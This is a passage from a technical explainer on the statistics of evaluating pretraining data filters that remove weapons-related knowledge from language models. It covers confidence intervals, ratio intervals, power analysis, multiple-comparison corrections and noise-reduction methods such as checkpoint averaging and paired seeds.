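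Letter preferences also make it hard to interpret the average of the ten runs, 25.86%. Ten models that all leaned towards D could reach this average without knowing anything, even though it is more than five standard errors above 25%.

### Normal, Wilson and exact intervals

The intervals above use the normal approximation, with the standard error calculated from the observed score instead of the true accuracy. This approximation fails when the score is close to 0% or 100%. The **Wilson interval** instead includes every true accuracy compatible with the observed score, using the standard error at that accuracy. The **exact interval**, also called Clopper-Pearson, uses the binomial distribution. It contains the true accuracy at least 95% of the time, and usually more, so it tends to be too wide.

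| Right answers | Normal 95% interval | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 217 of 868 | 22.1% to 27.9% | 22.2% to 28.0% | 22.2% to 28.0% |
| 10 of 40 | 11.6% to 38.4% | 14.2% to 40.2% | 12.7% to 41.2% |
| 2 of 100 | −0.7% to 4.7% | 0.6% to 7.0% | 0.2% to 7.0% |
| 0 of 100 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 3.6% |

The choice between the normal and exact intervals makes no practical difference on a whole hazard test, but it matters when a developer splits the test into topics. If a model gets 10 of 40 questions on one topic right, it could know as many as 18% of the answers according to the normal interval and 22% according to the exact one. Both limits are too high for 40 questions to show that a filter worked on that topic.

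The difference matters most for open-ended tests, where a model that can't do the task scores close to zero. If a model gets none of 100 questions right, the normal interval has zero width, which implies that its true score is exactly zero. The Wilson and exact intervals allow a true score of almost 4%. The normal interval's accuracy depends more on the number of right answers than on the number of questions. Madaan's runs averaged only 1.5% on MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems, but that is about 76 right answers, enough for the normal interval to work well.

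Bowyer and colleagues compared confidence interval methods on simulated tests with known true accuracies. At 100 questions, the normal-approximation 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, and advise treating each sub-task as a separate small test instead of relying on the size of the whole benchmark.

### A 33% reduction relative to chance

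Some studies report a filter's effect as the share of a model's above-chance accuracy that it removes. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, Anthropic, August 2025) used a small fine-tuned language model to score pretraining documents for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team removed documents above a threshold and trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. They drew the filtered set from a larger pool so that both sets had the same number of examples. At a threshold of 0.939, filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7 ± 0.4% to 30.8 ± 0.4%, which the team describes as a 33% reduction relative to the random baseline of 25%.

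The arithmetic is right, since the unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above chance and the filtered one 5.8, and 5.8/8.7 is 0.67. Under the guessing model, 0.67 is also the ratio of the shares of questions that the two models answer without guessing, which are 7.7% for the filtered model and 11.6% for the unfiltered one.

The post doesn't explain what the ± means or how many training runs each figure is based on. The ± may describe variation between evaluations, checkpoints or training runs. It can't be the ordinary question-sampling error of one pass through WMDP, because that would be at least 0.7 points at this accuracy, even with all 4,157 questions.

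If ±0.4 is an independent standard error for each score, Fieller's method gives a confidence interval for the ratio. Let *X* and *Y* be the unfiltered and filtered margins over chance, each with standard error *s*. For a candidate ratio *ρ*, the quantity *Y* − *ρX* should be zero apart from chance error, so the 95% interval contains every *ρ* for which

(*Y* − *ρX*)² ≤ 1.96² × *s*² × (1 + *ρ*²).

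With *X* = 8.7, *Y* = 5.8 and *s* = 0.4, the ratio lies between 0.56 and 0.78, a reduction of 22% to 44%. If ±0.4 is already a 95% margin, the reduction is about 28% to 39%. If each score comes from a single run and the seed standard deviation is 0.8 points, the value borrowed from ARC-Challenge, the reduction could be 9% to 53%, not counting uncertainty from the choice of questions.

The figure also depends on the assumed chance level. The same two scores would mean a 51% reduction if an ignorant model of this kind would score 28% on these questions, but a 27% reduction if it would score 23%.

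Chen and colleagues expected a second classifier to improve the filter, but adding it produced models that scored slightly higher on the hazard test than the unfiltered model. They suggest that real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones they had used to choose the classifier. That could explain why the filter removed too little, but removing documents about weapons should rarely teach a model more about them. Chance variation between runs may explain the rest. Dividing by 8.7 turns a 0.8-point deviation into a 9% one, so a weak filter can easily appear to increase the hazard. The post also reports no significant drop on its tests of harmless abilities, but doesn't state how large a drop those tests could have detected. It describes the mathematics results as noisier, with filtering helping at some thresholds and hurting at others.

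Ratios become much less reliable when the unfiltered model is close to chance. Suppose chance is 25%, the baseline scores 27%, the filtered model scores 26%, and each score has a standard error of 0.8 points. The above-chance score appears to fall by 50%, but Fieller's interval for the ratio runs from −0.3 to 2.9, so the filtered model's above-chance score could be almost three times the baseline's. If the baseline were less than about 1.6 points above chance, the interval would be unbounded. *Ratios* (2007), a guide to such intervals, explains that the limits are finite only when the denominator differs significantly from zero. Simpler formulas always return finite limits, but *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) cites proofs that any method that does so can miss its stated confidence level by an arbitrary amount.

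Reporting the drop in percentage points avoids dividing by the baseline's margin above chance, so the interval stays finite however close the baseline is to chance. If ±0.4 is again read as a standard error, the drop in the Anthropic experiment is 2.9 points, with a 95% interval of 1.8 to 4.0.

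## How many runs does a reliable comparison need?

If two filters differ by one point and the seed standard deviation is 0.8 points, a developer needs about 12 runs per filter to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they differ by three points, three runs per filter are enough. The number of runs needed grows with the square of the standard deviation and falls with the square of the difference, so small changes in either assumption can determine whether an experiment is feasible.

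### The formula for two filters

Suppose the developer trains *n* runs with each filter. Let σ be the seed standard deviation and δ the true difference between the filters. The average of *n* runs has a standard error of σ/√*n*, so the gap between two such averages has a standard error of

SE = σ√(2/*n*).

The developer claims a difference if the observed gap is larger than 1.96 SE. The observed gap varies around δ, and 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. The experiment therefore has 80% power when δ is 0.84 SE above the threshold:

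δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/*n*).

Solving for *n* gives

*n* = 2 × 2.80² × (σ/δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ/δ)² runs per filter.

Detecting a difference of δ points between two filters with 80% power, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, takes about 15.7σ²/δ² runs per filter, where σ is the standard deviation across seeds. With σ = 0.8 and δ = 1, this is 10.05, which rounds up to 11 runs. Detecting a difference of half a point takes 41. For 90% power, the 15.7 becomes 21.0.

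Finding a statistically significant difference takes many more runs than guessing which filter is better. In this example, four runs per filter reduce the chance of picking the wrong one to about 4%, but the measured gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors only 42% of the time.

The formula accounts only for variation between training runs. If the test's questions are a sample from a larger set, the comparison also has the 1.16-point error from the earlier 1,000-question example, which more runs cannot reduce. In that case, no number of runs would give 80% power to detect a difference smaller than about 3.2 points.

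### When the standard deviation is itself an estimate

The threshold of 1.96 SE is correct only if the developer knows σ. Usually the developer estimates σ from the same few runs, and with two runs per filter, the estimate is less than half the true value 22% of the time. When each filter's two scores happen to be close together, the estimated SE is too small, and an ordinary gap between the filters can look highly significant.

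The t-test corrects for this by raising the threshold by an amount that depends on the degrees of freedom, the number of independent pieces of information about the spread. Estimating each filter's average uses up one degree of freedom, so two filters with *n* runs each leave 2(*n* − 1).

| Runs per filter | Degrees of freedom | Threshold, in estimated standard errors | False alarms if the developer uses 1.96 anyway |
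|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4.30 | 19% |
| 3 | 4 | 2.78 | 12% |
| 5 | 8 | 2.31 | 9% |
| SD known | | 1.96 | 5% |

The next table gives the number of runs each filter needs for 80% power with this correction. The numbers in brackets are from the simple formula, which assumes σ is known.

| Seed standard deviation | Difference of 0.5 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 4 (3) | 3 (1) | 2 (1) | 2 (1) |
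| 0.5 points | 17 (16) | 6 (4) | 3 (1) | 2 (1) |
| 0.8 points | 42 (41) | 12 (11) | 4 (3) | 3 (2) |

The correction usually adds one or two runs per filter, which is a small share of 42 runs but can double or triple a small experiment. The standard deviations in the table cover most of the range that researchers have measured on multiple-choice tests. The bottom row, 0.8 points, applies to a hazard test of about 1,000 questions, though the true standard deviation may be higher.

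The t-test assumes that scores follow a bell curve and, in its simplest form, that both filters have the same seed standard deviation. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018), a tutorial on choosing the number of runs in reinforcement learning, warns that a test's stated error rates can be inaccurate when its assumptions are violated. A failed run, like the two among the fifty *PolyPythias* models, is one such violation. It shifts the average of three runs by a third of its own deviation and also inflates the estimated spread.

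A permutation test doesn't assume that scores are normally distributed. It measures how often randomly reassigning the scores to the two filters would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. But three runs per filter allow only 20 assignments, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20 = 0.10, and no result can be significant at the 5% level. Four runs per filter allow 70 assignments, which lowers the smallest possible p-value to 2/70 = 0.029.

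### What two, three or five runs can detect

Most teams fix the number of runs first, because they know their compute budget. The **minimum detectable difference** is then the useful quantity to calculate. It is the smallest true difference that the design can detect with 80% power.

| Runs per filter | Minimum detectable difference | SD 0.2 points | SD 0.5 points | SD 0.8 points | If σ were known |
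|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | | | | 4.0σ |
| 2 | 5.7σ | 1.1 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 2.8σ |
| 3 | 3.1σ | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.3σ |
| 5 | 2.0σ | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.8σ |

A comparison with two runs per filter has less power if the standard deviation σ must be estimated from those runs than a comparison with one run per filter and a known σ. Adding a third run per filter helps more than adding any later one, so a developer who has compute for only two should try hard to find a third or a trustworthy outside estimate of σ.

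The largest gap between two filtered models in the O'Brien study was 2.76 points on Robust MCQA. Three runs of each would have had about 80% power to detect a true difference of that size, if the researchers had chosen those two filters in advance. Before annealing, the models trained with the strict and mild pretraining filters differed by only two questions, or 0.23 points. Detecting a true difference of that size would take about 190 runs of each.

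In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), Card, Henderson and colleagues applied power analysis to the size of test sets in language research. For MRPC, which tests whether two sentences mean the same thing, they estimated a minimum detectable difference of 1.62 points, while papers claiming a new best result reported an average improvement of 0.63 points. They estimated that only 46% of the past comparisons they examined had adequate power. Their calculation treated the trained models as fixed, so including seed variation would make the problem look worse.

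They also recommend estimating power by simulation. The researcher writes a program that generates thousands of sets of fake results with an assumed difference and spread, runs the planned test on each set, and counts how often the test detects the difference. For a filter comparison, the program could draw each run's score from a bell curve and make 4% of runs fail, which the formula cannot include.

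More power also reduces how much the gaps that pass the threshold overstate the true difference. In the one-point example, with one run of each filter, those gaps average nearly three times the true difference. At 80% power, they average about 12% above it.

### How to get a standard deviation to plan with

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests running a pilot with about ten seeds to estimate the spread in results, choosing the smallest improvement worth detecting, and computing the number of seeds needed from those two figures.

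Ten pilot runs of the O'Brien model would take 156,000 H100 hours, twice as many as the whole experiment of one baseline and four variants, so a developer would have to run the pilot at a smaller scale. Even with ten runs, the 95% interval for σ extends from 0.69 to 1.83 times the estimate. Because the formula squares σ, a pilot that suggests ten runs per filter is compatible with a true requirement of 5 to 33. It is better to plan for a σ somewhat above the pilot's estimate.

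In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) recommend calling method A meaningfully better than method B only if one run of A would beat one run of B at least 75% of the time, rather than setting a minimum difference in points. They derived the 75% threshold from five small tasks, including image classification and fine-tuned language models. Their sample-size formula gives 29 runs of each method.

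A 75% chance of winning corresponds to a difference of 0.95σ, or 0.76 points when σ is 0.8. The t-test would need 19 runs per filter to detect this difference with 80% power. Their figure is higher mostly because they ask for 95% power. In the one-point example, the better filter has an 81% chance of winning, so the difference would count as meaningful by their standard, but a developer with one run of each filter could not know that.

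Their appendix gives the standard deviation of the difference between two unpaired scores as σ_A + σ_B, but the correct value is √(σ_A² + σ_B²). If the two standard deviations are equal, this mistake would double the estimated number of runs needed.

### One run per filter

If the developer knows σ, one run of each filter is a legitimate experiment. The gap has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, so it is significant at the 5% level if it is larger than

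1.96 × √2 × σ ≈ 2.8σ.

The threshold is 0.6 points when σ is 0.2, 1.4 points when it is 0.5 and 2.2 points when it is 0.8. For a comparison to pass it 80% of the time, the true difference has to be 4.0σ, or 3.2 points when σ is 0.8.

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, a study of warm-up training on artificial data, ran most of its configurations once and repeated only one. In the repeated configuration, the unmodified model's average over ten tests had a standard deviation of 0.25 points. If that value holds for the other configurations, two runs must differ by about 0.7 points before seed variance alone becomes an unlikely explanation. Eight of the study's twelve measured gains from the warm-up are larger than that. Consistent results across settings are also a kind of replication. Eleven of the twelve gains were positive, and luck alone would produce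 at least eleven positive gains only 0.3% of the time.

Researchers who don't know σ often use an informal threshold. Bouthillier and colleagues simulated comparing two methods with one run each and a threshold of about 2σ, the typical improvement in published papers. This rule declared a winner in about 10% of cases where neither method was better, and missed about 75% of meaningful differences. Averaging 50 runs with the same threshold reduced false alarms to below 5%, but the rule then missed about 90% of meaningful differences, because most of them are smaller than 2σ and averaging removes the luck that had pushed some of them above the threshold.

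A cheaper design than repeating everything is to repeat only the baseline. Suppose the developer has *m* baseline runs with average *x̄* and estimated standard deviation *s*, and one run of a new filter with score *y*. If the filter did nothing, *y* would be one more draw from the baseline's distribution. The test statistic is

*t* = (*y* − *x̄*)/(*s*√(1 + 1/*m*)),

with *m* − 1 degrees of freedom. The 1 under the root is the variance of the new run, and 1/*m* is that of the baseline's average.

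| Baseline runs | Gap needed, in estimated SDs | Gap needed if the estimate is 0.8 points | True difference for 80% power if σ is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.0 | 4.0 points | 5.2 points |
| 5 | 3.0 | 2.4 points | 3.3 points |
| 10 | 2.4 | 1.9 points | 2.6 points |
| Very many | 2.0 | 1.6 points | 2.2 points |

The O'Brien filters lowered Robust MCQA scores by 6 to 9 points. Five baseline runs and one run of each filter would therefore be enough to show that such a filter works, as long as filtering doesn't change the spread between seeds. This design is much less useful for finding the best filter. If two filters have one run each and are compared using the baseline's standard deviation, their scores must differ by at least 3.9 estimated standard deviations, or 3.1 points, for the difference to be statistically significant.

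### Several filters at once

Comparing more filters makes a false positive more likely. Suppose a developer trains a baseline and four variants, all with the same true score, and tests each of the ten pairs at the 5% level. The chance that at least one pair looks significant is 29%. It would be 40% if the pairs were independent, but they share runs.

The simplest remedy is the **Bonferroni correction**, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons, each one must pass at the 0.5% level. The 1.96 in the formula becomes 2.81 and the multiplier rises from 15.7 to 26.6, so the one-point example needs 17 or 18 runs per filter instead of 10 or 11. If the developer only compares the four variants with the baseline, there are four comparisons, so the multiplier is 22.3 and the example needs about 15 runs per filter.

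**Holm's correction** is never less powerful than Bonferroni's. For ten tests, it sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, tests the smallest at 5%/10, the next at 5%/9 and so on, and stops at the first result that isn't significant. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study that trains language models with random rewards, applied it separately to seven groups of 10 to 150 tests. The study treats the training seed as the unit of replication and notes that its 200 evaluation questions are not 200 independent training seeds.

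The correction depends on how many tests share a group, so a developer should fix the groups before seeing any scores. Dividing ten comparisons into ten groups of one would remove the correction altogether. With the correction, permutation tests also need more runs. The smallest of ten p-values must reach the 0.5% level, which takes six runs per filter because five runs can't give a p-value below 0.8%.

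The correction becomes very strict as the number of filters grows. Bouthillier and colleagues note that in a competition with hundreds of entrants, the choice of winner is necessarily somewhat arbitrary. They advise researchers to highlight every method within the significance bounds of the best one. For filters, this would mean reporting all the leading variants that the experiment couldn't distinguish. The developer could then pick the one that costs least or removes the least harmless text.

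### The score of the winner is too good

The winner's score is a biased estimate even if the developer makes no claim of significance. If several filters are equally good and each has one run, the filter with the lowest hazard score is the one with the luckiest run. The best of five equal filters scores on average 1.16σ better than its true value, and the best of ten 1.54σ, which is 0.9 and 1.2 points at σ = 0.8. With *n* runs per filter, the overstatement shrinks by a factor of √*n*. It is also smaller when the filters really differ, because the winner's rank then depends less on luck.

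In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT, an earlier language model, 2,100 times across four tasks, changing only the seeds. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, their best run scored 77.3, while two earlier papers had reported 70.0 and 70.4 for the same model. The expected best score was still rising at their largest number of runs. This is an extreme case, since RTE had only 277 validation questions and some of the runs failed to learn, but a team that tries ten filters and publishes the best score is also picking the best of several noisy runs, on a smaller scale.

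Training the winning filter again with a new seed and reporting only the new score removes the selection bias. The new run played no part in choosing the filter, so seed noise is as likely to lower its score as to raise it. Averaging the new score with the original would keep part of the bias.

### Dividing runs between the baseline and the variants

When *K* variants each face the same baseline, every comparison uses the baseline's average, so a baseline run is worth more than a run of any one variant. Let the baseline have *n*₀ runs and each variant *n*. The variance of each comparison is σ²(1/*n*₀ + 1/*n*), and for a fixed total of *n*₀ + *Kn* runs it is smallest when

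*n*₀ = √*K* × *n*.

With four variants, the baseline should have twice as many runs as each variant. If there are 30 runs in total, ten for the baseline and five for each variant give a standard error of 0.44 points on the difference between a variant and the baseline, at σ = 0.8. Six runs each would give 0.46, so the gain is small.

The rule gives the baseline too many runs when the goal is to choose between filters. A good filter differs from the baseline by several points, which takes few runs to detect, whereas two good filters may differ by one point, and extra baseline runs don't help measure that difference. A developer who mainly wants to rank four filters could give the baseline two runs and each filter seven. The standard error of the difference between two filters is then 0.43 points, compared with 0.51 when the baseline gets ten runs and each filter gets five. The standard error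 of the difference between a filter and the baseline is 0.64 points, which is still small enough to detect a 6-point drop.

Extra baseline runs are worthwhile when the developer wants to show that filtering doesn't harm general ability, because each variant is compared with the baseline and the differences are small.

### What thirty runs cost

Training a baseline and four variants six times each takes thirty runs. Pooling the variance within the five groups gives 25 degrees of freedom. At σ = 0.8, the experiment has 80% power to detect a difference of 1.3 points between two configurations chosen in advance. With a Bonferroni correction for all ten pairs, the detectable difference rises to 1.8 points.

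| Model | One run (GPU hours) | 5 configurations × 1 run | × 3 runs | × 6 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters (Heineman and colleagues) | 1,150 | 5,750 | 17,250 | 34,500 |
| 3 billion parameters, 21 billion tokens (the warm-up study) | 1,136 | 5,680 | 17,040 | 34,080 |
| 6.9 billion parameters, 550 billion tokens (O'Brien and colleagues) | 15,600 | 78,000 | 234,000 | 468,000 |

The rows use different graphics cards, so they are only roughly comparable. At the scale of the O'Brien study, the thirty runs would take a cluster of 128 H100s about five months. They would cost nearly $1.2 million at about $2.50 per GPU hour, the rate implied by Allen-Zhu's figures for an 8-billion-parameter run. That is two and a half times the value of the contract that covered all of the project's pretraining, and the experiment still couldn't reliably detect a one-point difference.

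All thirty runs of the 3-billion-parameter model together take about half as much computation as a single O'Brien run, by the same estimate of 8.32 operations per parameter per token.

### Repeat, scale up or try more filters?

One reason for doing a single larger run is that a filter's effect may depend on scale. A small model may learn so little hazardous biology that it scores near chance even without a filter, in which case no number of repetitions can show a difference between filters. The developer also releases one model, not the average of six, and can measure that model's hazard score directly. One run on each side is also enough for the comparison if the expected effect is more than about 4σ (3.2 points at σ = 0.8), as it is in most comparisons of a strict filter with no filter.

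A developer who only wants a good filter doesn't need to prove that it is better than the others, which strengthens the case for testing more variants. If the developer trains a model once with each of two filters and picks the one with the better score, a wrong choice is likely only when the filters are nearly equal, and then the loss in score is small. With σ = 0.8, the expected loss from wrong choices is at most 0.19 points, whatever the true difference between the filters.

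Suppose a developer has a budget of twelve runs and picks the filter with the best average score. The candidates' true scores have a standard deviation of either 1 point or 0.3 points, and σ = 0.8. The table shows how much better the chosen filter really is than an average candidate, and how much its measured score overstates its true score.

| Design | Real gain, filters vary by 1 point | Overstatement | Real gain, filters vary by 0.3 points | Overstatement |
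|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 variants, 1 run each | 1.27 | 0.81 | 0.17 | 1.22 |
| 6 variants, 2 runs each | 1.10 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| 4 variants, 3 runs each | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| 3 variants, 4 runs each | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.27 |

If the candidate filters differ a lot, testing twelve once each finds a better one than testing a few repeatedly. If they barely differ, neither the choice of filter nor the design of the comparison matters much. Testing many filters once each does make the winner's measured score much too good. These figures also depend on the extra variants being as promising as the first ones, which may not be true once a team has tried its best ideas.

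Repeated runs are necessary when the claim is about the filter and the difference is small. If a paper reports that strict filtering beats mild filtering by a point, other developers may rely on that result when they train with other seeds, and a single lucky run could mislead them all. In the warm-up study, the first seed showed a gain of 1.9 points from the warm-up on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science facts, but the next two showed gains of 0.2 and 0.0. On the average of ten tests, the three gains were 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7, so a single seed would have given the right answer. A hazard score is a single test, so it is closer to the OpenBookQA case.

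The warm-up study used three seeds for one setting and a single run for each of the others, a sensible compromise for an effect of almost 2 points on an average that varies little between seeds. Even three runs per side would be too few to detect a 1-point difference on a hazard test, where the minimum detectable difference with that many runs is about 2.5 points.

To find a good filter and support the claim that it is better, a developer with thirty runs could try fourteen filters once each, then train with the two best eight more times each, using new seeds. Using only the new runs for the final comparison removes the selection bias, and eight runs per filter detect a difference of 1.2 points with 80% power at σ = 0.8. The five-by-six design covers only five filters, and the smallest difference it detects with the same power is 1.8 points because it has to correct for ten comparisons.

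## How can a few runs be made to tell more?

Halving the seed standard deviation would cut the number of runs a comparison needs by roughly three quarters. Several methods reduce this variation, or cancel part of it, with little or no extra training.

### Averaging the last checkpoints

The score of a finished run contains two kinds of luck. The run's *offset* is the amount by which it sits above or below the average run with the same filter throughout the end of training. *Step noise* is the movement of the score from one checkpoint to the next. If the evaluator averages the scores of the last *c* checkpoints, and these are far enough apart for their step noise to be independent, the seed standard deviation becomes

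SD = √(σ_offset² + σ_step²/*c*).

The extra evaluations cost almost nothing compared with training.

Scores on ARC-Challenge span 1.7 points over the last 30 checkpoints, which implies step noise of about 0.42 points, because the range of 30 draws from a normal distribution averages 4.1 standard deviations. Suppose that a hazard test has the same step noise and a seed standard deviation of 0.8. The offset shared by all of a run's checkpoints then has a standard deviation of √(0.8² − 0.42²) ≈ 0.68. Averaging five checkpoints lowers the total standard deviation from 0.8 to 0.71, which cuts the runs per filter needed to detect a one-point difference from 11 to 8. Averaging twenty still leaves 8 runs per filter. Averaging more checkpoints cannot lower the total below 0.68, because it does not reduce the offset.

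Heineman and colleagues took models trained on 25 text collections and counted how often a pair of 60-million-parameter models ranked two collections in the same order as a pair of 1-billion-parameter models. Averaging the last five checkpoints at both sizes raised this agreement from 62% to 77% for the average accuracy over 30 tests. It made little difference on single tests. Agreement fell from 82.9% to 82.0% on ARC-Challenge, a change of fewer than three of the 300 pairs of collections, and stayed at 89% on MMLU. A hazard score comes from a single test, so a developer should expect little gain from averaging. The team notes that averaging reduces only one of many sources of noise.

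Averaging also protects against a bad last checkpoint. To find out how many checkpoints are needed to estimate step noise well, the team drew random subsets from the last 30 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model and compared each subset's standard deviation with that of all 30. On MMLU, the standard deviation of five checkpoints was less than double that of all 30 in 83% of draws. Five checkpoints drawn from 30 also have an 83% chance of missing any particular one, so most of the spread on MMLU seems to come from a single anomalous checkpoint. If that had been the last checkpoint, anyone comparing final scores would have attributed the anomaly to the filter.

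### Can step noise replace seed noise?

Heineman and colleagues use step noise, which can be measured from a single run, as a proxy for seed noise. They do so because the two were closely correlated across benchmarks in their twenty-run experiment (an R² of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order).

Step noise can stand in for the seed standard deviation when ranking tests by noisiness, which is what they used it for. It doesn't work for planning the number of runs, which requires knowing the ratio between the two. If the seed standard deviation were 2.5 times the step noise on every test, the R² would be 1, but a developer who put the step noise into the sample-size formula would train only about a sixth of the runs needed.

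A high R² is also easier to obtain when the tests differ widely in noise. In models of 1.5 billion parameters, step noise was 0.4% of the average score on PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and 3.0% on OpenBookQA. Even a rough relationship yields a strong correlation across a sevenfold range, but that correlation may be of little use for comparing two science tests with similar noise.

A developer can still estimate the seed standard deviation from step noise by using a pilot to find the ratio between them. Suppose five small runs show that the seed standard deviation is about 1.8 times the step noise, averaged over twenty general tests. If the hazard test has step noise of 0.45 points in one full-size run, the estimated seed standard deviation is about 0.8 points. This assumes the ratio is the same for large models and for the hazard test, which nobody has checked. Estimating the step noise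 takes about twenty checkpoints, which give a value within 20% of the truth nearly 80% of the time, compared with only about 40% for five checkpoints.

### Scoring by probability

Accuracy counts each answer as right or wrong. If a model gives two options almost equal probability, a tiny change in its weights can flip the answer. A score based on the probability of the right answer changes only slightly in that case, so it removes some noise unrelated to the model's ability.

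Madaan and colleagues compared the two kinds of score across their ten seeds using a signal-to-noise ratio, each test's average score divided by its standard deviation. On ARC-Challenge, the ratio was 46 for accuracy and 382 for probability, which looks like an eightfold improvement.

Most of that improvement comes from the chance level. Random guessing gives the right answer a probability of about 25%, and this 25% counts as signal in the ratio. Adding 100 points to every model's score would raise the ratio further without making any two models easier to tell apart. Subtracting the chance level first gives a better idea of how many standard deviations separate the model from random guessing.

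| Test | Score used | Average (%) | Seed SD (points) | Average/SD | (Average − chance)/SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Accuracy | 39.71 | 0.87 | 46 | 17 |
| ARC-Challenge | Probability | 26.84 | 0.07 | 382 | 26 |
| MMLU | Accuracy | 25.86 | 0.49 | 52 | 1.7 |
| MMLU | Probability | 25.11 | 0.07 | 348 | 1.5 |
| MMLU, cloze scoring | Accuracy | 37.47 | 0.12 | 303 | 101 |
| MMLU, cloze scoring | Probability | 26.98 | 0.04 | 678 | 50 |
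| PIQA (chance 50%) | Accuracy | 76.93 | 0.39 | 199 | 70 |
| PIQA (chance 50%) | Probability | 51.68 | 0.03 | 1,641 | 53 |

Two filters are easier to tell apart when the difference between their scores is larger relative to the standard deviation. By this measure, after subtracting chance performance, probability is about 1.5 times as good as accuracy on ARC-Challenge, slightly worse on MMLU and PIQA, and half as good on the cloze version of MMLU. Suppose that a filter lowers a model's above-chance score on ARC-Challenge by a tenth under either metric. The difference is then 1.7 standard deviations in accuracy and 2.6 in probability, so detecting it takes 6 runs per filter with accuracy and 3 with probability.

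The bigger gain in the table comes from cloze scoring. The models' scores were less than two standard deviations above random guessing on the letter-answer version of MMLU, and about a hundred above it on the cloze version. Madaan's team also measured how steadily scores rose during training with a rank correlation that equals 1 if every checkpoint beats the one before. It was 0.09 for the letter version and 0.95 for cloze. They recommend cloze scoring for comparing pretraining choices at small scale. Across 70 fully trained models, scores on the two versions had a correlation of 0.92, so the cloze result usually carries over, although the strongest models do better with letters. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, for instance, scored 78.7% with letters and 60.6% with cloze. The advantage of cloze scoring should be smaller for a model like O'Brien's baseline, which can already answer with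 letters.

### A signal-to-noise ratio for comparing data

Heineman and colleagues define signal in a way that suits filters better, as the gap between the best and worst of the 25 models trained on different collections. Their noise is the step noise. Dividing signal by noise cancels the average score, so the chance level can't inflate the ratio.

Even if all 25 models had the same true score and differed only by step noise, the best and worst would be 3.9 standard deviations apart on average. The ratio of 6.6 for accuracy on ARC-Challenge is therefore not far above what identical collections would produce. On BoolQ the ratio was 1.5, and 150-million-parameter models predicted the ranking at 1 billion parameters for only 48% of pairs, which is no better than chance.

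The team then replaced accuracy with bits per byte, which measures how improbable the correct answer's text is under the model, relative to its length. The ratio rose from 6.6 to 44.8 on ARC-Challenge and from 9.8 to 35.9 on MMLU. Agreement between the 150-million- and 1-billion-parameter rankings rose from 83% to 95% on ARC-Challenge and from 89% to 92% on MMLU, but didn't improve on PIQA.

These agreement figures compare bits per byte at one size with bits per byte at another, so they show that the measure is stable but don't show whether it ranks data in the same order as accuracy does. This is a serious gap for a hazard filter because bits per byte ignores the wrong options. A filter that removed a lot of scientific prose could make every technical answer more surprising, true or false, and so appear to have removed knowledge. Madaan's probability score avoids part of this problem because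 it compares the options with each other.

Perplexity, a related measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, can be misleading. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested putting each document's web address in front of its text. A standard model trained on 240 billion tokens had a perplexity of 12.9, and a model trained with addresses on 160 billion tokens had a worse perplexity of 13.3, but both averaged 56.7 on ten tests. A developer who wants a smoother score than accuracy should therefore choose it before seeing results and report accuracy alongside it.

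A developer can also drop the noisier parts of a test. Keeping only the 16 MMLU subjects with the best signal-to-noise ratio improved Heineman's agreement measure by 2.6 points, even though the shorter test had far fewer questions. Half of the 20 subjects with the most labelling errors were among the 20 with the worst ratios, so the method probably removed some bad questions. Madaan's team removed individual questions that did little to distinguish strong models from weak ones, but this barely reduced the noise. Questions that separated weak models often failed to separate strong ones. On a hazard test, dropping topics also changes what the score measures, so a developer would need to choose which topics to drop using models outside the filter comparison.

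### Giving two filters the same seed

If a lucky seed is lucky for both filters, training both with it cancels the luck. Let ρ be the correlation between the scores of two filters that share a seed. The variance of the gap between one run of each is

2σ²(1 − ρ),

so the number of runs needed falls by the factor 1 − ρ. A correlation of 0.5 would halve it.

Suppose that filter A scores 34.0, 35.1 and 33.6 with three seeds, and filter B scores 34.9, 36.2 and 34.3 with the same three. The gaps are 0.9, 1.1 and 0.7. Their average is 0.9 and their standard deviation is 0.2, so the average gap is 7.8 standard errors from zero, past the threshold of 4.30 for three pairs. If we ignore the pairing, the seeds' large effect on both filters counts as noise, and the same gap is only 1.25 standard errors from zero, below the threshold of 2.78.

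In this invented example, the scores of runs that share a seed are almost perfectly correlated across the two filters. If they were uncorrelated, pairing would weaken the test, because three pairs leave two degrees of freedom and six unpaired runs leave four. With three seeds, pairing lowers the gap needed for significance only if the correlation ρ is above about 0.58. With five seeds, the threshold is 0.31. The developer also has to choose the paired or unpaired test in advance, since picking whichever gives the better result produces more false alarms.

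There is little reason to expect a high ρ when filters act from the first token, because two filtered runs with the same seed share little beyond their initial weights. Nobody has published a measurement of ρ for this case. The correlation should be higher when the filters differ in few documents, when those documents come late in training, or when the filter leaves the text in place but stops the model from learning from it.

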